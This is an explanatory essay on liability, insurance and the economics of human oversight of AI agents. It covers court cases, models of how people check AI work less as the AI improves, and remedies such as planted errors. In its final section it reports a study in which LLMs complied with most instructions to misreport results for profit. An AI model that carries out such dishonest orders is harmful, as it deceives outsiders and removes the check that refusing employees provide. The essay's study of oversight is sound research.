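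A model owns nothing, so making it liable would not compensate anyone or, on this theory, lead to more careful behavior. Liability therefore has to fall on someone who has assets and can influence what the AI agent does, usually the provider or the company that deploys it.

### Who is liable for an AI agent?

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes several legal grounds on which companies that provide AI agents could face a claim. In the United States, a court that treats an agent as a defective product can hold anyone in the supply chain strictly liable. If the court treats the agent's work as a service, it normally asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care.

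The supplier whose files were published might therefore sue the software company over a defective product. It might sue the firm that used the AI agent, either for choosing the agent without proper checks (negligent hiring) or for failing to monitor it (negligent supervision). It might also argue that the firm is liable for the agent's conduct as an employer is for an employee's (vicarious liability). That argument normally fails if the relationship is more like hiring an independent contractor.

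Gabison and Xian think that negligence with possible vicarious liability fits better as AI agents become more autonomous. They also note that current AI agents cannot really consent to an agency relationship, which is one reason other scholars prefer product liability. The choice affects who takes care. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to make the model safer even where no court could identify a careless decision, while liability for negligent supervision gives the deployer a reason to limit the AI agent's permissions and watch what it does.

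Where one AI agent directs others, Gabison and Xian warn that holding only the directing agent liable gives nobody a reason to improve the others. The company behind the directing agent therefore needs a way to pass losses on to the other agents' suppliers. A contract could do this, but a small supplier might be unable to pay. Gabison and Xian expect liability to matter most where reputation is a weak incentive, for instance where customers buy only once or one supplier dominates the market.

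Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. The law therefore prevents a company from shifting blame onto software that can't pay, but it does not specify how the developer and the user should share the loss.

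A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defence in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$800. The same year, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not find Workday liable in that ruling.

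The European Union's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury to people, damage to their property and loss of their data, but not a firm's financial loss from a missed price clause. The firm would normally have to rely on its contract to recover that loss.

### Deposits and insurance

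An agent or its provider can also set aside a stake in advance, for example as a deposit. If the principal catches carelessness 30% of the time, a deposit of 33.3 that carries over from task to task gives the agent as much to lose as an established agent has in future fees. If the agent also earns interest on the deposit, the fee only needs to be 10. A deposit is therefore most useful for a new company that has no reputation to lose.

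As with audits, a principal who holds an agent's deposit is tempted to accuse the agent falsely and keep the deposit. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that when pay rises with years of service, the employer similarly gains by dismissing people just before the higher pay begins. Su's proposal to hold back part of an AI agent's computing budget until the agent has lasted through several reviews has the same weakness, because the principal could reset the agent just before the rest of the budget is due.

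Putting the deposit in escrow, as Hua and colleagues propose, removes much of this temptation.

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they deploy AI agents. In the example above, a minimum of 250 would keep out every company too poor to take care under strict liability. But it would also keep out a company with assets of 100 whose service is worth 80 per task, more than the 50 of harm it does on average. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, partly because a higher one would keep out companies like this.

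Compulsory insurance lets poorer companies stay in business while paying for the risk they create. Many of them would not buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought full cover would spend seven tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. Suppose the law requires the provider to insure the full 1,000. If the insurer can observe care, a fair premium is 10 for a careful provider and 50 for a careless one. Even a provider with very few assets then spends 10 on care to save 40 on the premium.

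If the insurer can't observe care, the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for any harm, so the provider gains nothing from taking care. Full cover can then be worse than no insurance. A provider with assets of 300 would take care if it were uninsured but not if it were fully covered, so insurance raises expected harm from 10 to 50. A deductible of 250 would make care worthwhile again, if the provider could still pay it after an accident. Shavell points out that the premium makes this harder, because it leaves the provider with fewer assets to lose.

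Shavell's 1986 paper contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can often verify cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may not be able to judge. Similarly, an insurer can check whether an AI agent needs a person's approval before it deletes files, but will find it much harder to check whether that person reads the request first. A deployer with generous cover may therefore keep the approval step that its policy requires but give the employee too little time to review requests properly.

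Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. Since 2025, Armilla has offered policies through the Lloyd's market that pay out when a model performs worse than the insurer expected from an initial assessment. Such a policy helps if the model gets worse, but not if the model neglected part of the work from the start and the assessment missed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, so it can link cover to some kinds of care.

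Other insurers are withdrawing cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would remove cover for almost any use of AI from some professional and directors' policies.

One reason for insurers to be cautious is that many customers rely on the same models. If 1,000 insured companies each have an independent 1% chance of a claim, the insurer can expect about 10 claims, usually give or take a few. If a single fault in one model would cause all the claims, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The insurer's average cost is the same, but it needs far more capital to be sure it can pay.

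An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy deployer bear its own losses, which gives it more reason to check what its AI agents do. A deployer with few assets has no more reason to check than before, and its victims are less likely to receive compensation.

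## Who makes sure that the people who check do their part?

A deployer that would bear the whole loss from a bad result still has to ask an employee to check the AI agent's work, and the employee's effort is hidden too. An approved list of 300 contracts looks the same whether the employee compared every entry with its contract or just scrolled to the end and clicked "approve".

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised this problem in a 1972 article on why firms exist. They started from the team problem that Holmström later formalised, in which each member has a reason to slack. One person can specialise in watching the others, but then someone has to monitor the monitor. Their answer was to make the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. A careless monitor then loses their own money, so nobody needs to watch them.

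An owner who reads the AI agent's list herself keeps the money saved by catching an error. When a salaried employee reads it, that money goes to the firm. The owner delegated the review to save time, so people with only a small stake in the result do most of the checking.

### Why better AI can mean less checking

Suppose that checking one entry costs the employee 1 in time and attention, and that a check finds any error. A missed error costs the employee 20 on average, say through a worse performance review. If a share e of the entries is wrong, checking pays for the employee only when

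20e > 1

which means an error rate above 5%. If a missed error costs the firm 200, the firm wants checks whenever 200e > 1, or down to an error rate of 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, the employee has no reason to make the checks that the firm wants.

| Entries the AI agent gets wrong | Does the employee check? | Cost of checking, per entry | Firm's loss from missed errors, per entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
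| 6% | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1% | No | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5% | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the firm replaces an AI agent that gets 6% of entries wrong with one that gets 4% wrong, the total cost therefore becomes eight times as high. The firm gains from better AI only once the error rate is below 0.5%.

The employee also has to guess the error rate, and the order of checking can mislead them. Suppose the AI agent read the first fifty contracts carefully and guessed the rest. An employee who starts at the top may find fifty correct entries in a row, which would happen only 8% of the time if 5% of all entries were wrong. Stopping there seems reasonable, but the guessed entries come next. Checking in random order avoids this problem.

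Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a similar conflict in which effort falls gradually. A person investigates several projects and learns what they are worth with probability e, which is also the person's effort. An AI learns this with probability E, at no extra cost. If the AI has the final say, the person's findings matter only when the AI has learned nothing, so the person works until

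(1 − E)·b = g′(e)

where b is what the person gains from their preferred project and g′(e) is the cost of slightly more effort. With b = 1 and an effort cost of ½e², effort is 1 − E, so every improvement in the AI reduces it by the same amount.

Suppose the firm gets 100 from the project the AI would choose and 80 from the one the person would choose. Its average payoff is then

100E + 80(1 − E)²

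This is 80 without any AI, 70 if the AI succeeds half the time, and 91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The firm is better off with the AI only if E is above 0.75. Giving the person the final say encourages more effort, but the firm then gets the person's favourite project more often.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one biased towards choices the person dislikes, so that the person keeps working. Their model leaves out incentive pay, which can be a much cheaper solution. In the contract review, at an error rate of 4%, a bonus of 5 for each error found makes checking only just worthwhile, because 0.04 × (20 + 5) = 1. The bonus costs the firm an average of 0.2 per entry and prevents a loss of 8.

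### Do people check less when the AI is better?

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive either no AI advice or advice that was about 75%, 85% or over 99% accurate, and told them which. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main results cover each recruiter's last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

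| AI advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4 |
| Over 99% accurate | 18.8 | 84.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not open significantly more of the applicant's information, and the gap of one percentage point in correct decisions was not significant either (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, those with the worse AI did slightly better, but this result is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Dell'Acqua nevertheless concludes that getting the best from people and AI together may require lower-quality AI.

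The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the experiment shows that poor advice made people look harder but doesn't show that good advice made them stop looking. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the 85% AI were only 74% accurate, so the AI would have done better alone. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. He also notes that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, so recruiters may have responded to the wording as well as the accuracy figures.

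The extra ten seconds per application also achieved little, because the 75% AI alone would have been about as accurate as the recruiters who used it. An employer should therefore find out whether its checkers can recognise an error before paying them to check more carefully.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer a problem close to the 5% calculation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and could check every line with nine lookups. The prompt set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 minutes out of 600) contained an error. In the 120 reviews where the researchers told Sonnet the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine 96% of the time, and it switched from none to nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%.

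This reviewer used partial checks too little. In another part of the experiment, a single lookup caught 32% of errors. At that catch rate, one lookup is better than none once 1.6% of drafts are wrong, and better than nine until about 6% are wrong. The paper notes that the mistake did little harm in this task, and that the results are not direct evidence about people.

An AI reviewer may have one advantage. An employee weighs their own loss of 20 from a missed error, but a firm can tell an AI reviewer that the loss is 200. If the reviewer acts on that figure, it will keep checking until errors are rare enough that the firm would want it to stop. The firm still has to find out whether the reviewer can recognise the errors, especially if the reviewer shares blind spots with the AI agent that made them.

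Better AI may also change who agrees to check. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models reviewers of scientific papers who can decline the request, review the paper themselves, or accept and let an AI write the review. Once the AI is good enough, less conscientious people who used to decline start to accept. The journal finds more reviewers, but a smaller share of them do the work themselves. An employer that asks for volunteers to oversee its AI agents could face the same problem.

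### What a check takes in practice

Most checks are harder than comparing one entry with one contract. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The AI agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies.

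The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team then reviewed its method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. A checker who compared only the final numbers would have approved a method that could fail on another video.

Reviewing the method can take far longer than reviewing the answer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating AI agents had to find which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If that raises the employee's cost of checking from 1 to 30, and a missed error costs them 20, they will never check, even if every answer is wrong.

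The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, classifying when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's front legs alternate, so if the two lines did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A check like this could reduce the employee's cost from 1 to 0.1, which would make checking worthwhile at error rates as low as 0.5%.

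Such a plot won't reveal every error. Python numbers list items from 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from 1. An AI agent that passes data between the two can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. The researcher had to know about this kind of error before he could look for it.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and control it. They find that developers often focus on the intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the AI agent has done. They want employers to give checkers time, training and the authority to stop an AI agent. Otherwise the checker becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm.

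### How can an employer get better checking?

Naming one employee as responsible for each approval gives that employee more to lose by missing an error. If the loss rises from 20 to 50 and a check takes effort worth 1, the employee will check when the error rate is above 2%, instead of above 5%. But if a check takes effort worth 30, even the higher loss will lead the employee to check only when the error rate is above 60%, and naming someone mainly determines who gets blamed.

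*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more noticeable. These findings support both making checks easier and raising the stakes. The book warns, however, that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates AI agents that work for long periods.

Paying employees a bonus for each error they find works in principle at any error rate. If 1% of entries contain errors, the bonus has to be 80, since 0.01 × (20 + 80) = 1. That costs the firm an average of 0.8 per entry and saves it 2. But an employee who checks 100 entries has a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning no bonus. Employees also gain by reporting doubtful cases as errors, so someone has to confirm each report. And they lose income if they help the developer prevent errors. Dell'Acqua's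 experiment can't show whether bonuses improve checking, because every recruiter was offered the same one.

The firm could pay employees to check the AI's work if it can observe them checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a reward that covers a fifth of the worker's cost of scrutiny. In the model, more workers then verify the AI's output and fewer produce worse work by relying on it, although the effect on compliance with the firm's wishes varies with the worker's ability. In the contract review, the same reward would lower the employee's threshold from 5% to 4%. The weakness is that the firm can tell from a log that the employee opened a contract, but not that they read it.

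A third possibility is to pay checkers for using a good method. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out when an AI assistant was wrong. The researchers planned to have a second AI imitate each person's strategy on other questions. Some participants were promised £6 if this raised accuracy by at least 10%, while others were promised only that they would be told if it did. Comparing the two groups directly tests the effect of paying for checking. Because the payment depends on how well the strategy works on other questions, participants cannot earn it by clicking through the answers or inventing errors.

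Planting errors is another way to give the employee a reason to check. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If 3 of the 300 entries are really wrong, planting 12 more errors among them brings the error rate to 5%, where checking becomes worthwhile for the employee. This assumes that missing a planted error is as bad for the employee as missing a real one. The firm can make sure of that, because it always knows when the employee has missed a planted error. The planted errors must resemble the AI agent's real mistakes, or the employee will learn to spot only the fakes. The firm also has to remove any planted errors that the employee misses.

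Sampling the employee's reviews is less efficient if the firm looks only for missed errors. At an error rate of 1%, the owner would have to recheck about 1,000 entries to see how the employee handled ten errors. Checking whether the employee opened the contracts at all takes much less work. If the employee skipped 250 of the 300, three entries chosen at random have a 99.5% chance of including at least one skipped entry. The owner can easily look up three entries herself, so the chain of monitors can end with her, the residual claimant, as Alchian and Demsetz proposed, without her repeating the review.

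These figures for planted errors and sampling come from calculations, not from experiments on people who check AI agents. They also assume that the owner wants the errors found.

### When the principal gains from the misconduct

A residual claimant has good reason to stop an AI agent from neglecting the work, but not to stop it from cheating outsiders if the firm keeps the proceeds. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people instruct a machine when cheating pays. Participants rolled a die ten times and each time earned the number they reported in cents. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

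Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, in one of three ways:

| How the participant reported | Honest participants (%) |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95 |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | 75 |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50 |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15 |

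A second study with 801 people, in which delegation was voluntary, found very similar results among those who delegated. The last figure depends partly on a strict definition of cheating, which included setting the dial even slightly short of full accuracy. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how dishonest cheating feels. To cheat with a rule, a participant has to write an instruction to report, say, a three as a six. With the dial, the participant asks only for profit and leaves the machine to work out how to get it. This makes it easier for people to keep seeing themselves as honest and to deny afterwards that they asked for anything wrong.

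A vague instruction also leaves the checker without a standard. An employee can check a reported three against the actual roll, but cannot tell from "maximise profit" which reports to reject. A vague instruction doesn't prove bad intent, because spelling out every detail can defeat the purpose of delegating. Passi and Singh's biologists debated how much of the method to specify for this reason. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a manager was saving time or avoiding an explicit order to cheat.

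The results were less extreme when participants gave instructions in ordinary language, as people usually do with AI agents. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the participants' own classification, which is similar to the rate with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that participants asked for more cheating from machines than from people.

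The larger difference was in whether the agents complied. About half of the human agents who received instructions to cheat fully refused, even though they were paid to comply. Köbis and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But the comparison suggests that when a firm delegates to AI, it can lose the check provided by employees who refuse dishonest orders.

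Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than a specific statement that misreporting the die was forbidden under any circumstances. The specific statement worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the participant's own instructions. A principal who wants the AI agent to cheat will not add such a statement. The provider could, but it would have to anticipate the particular form of cheating in every task.
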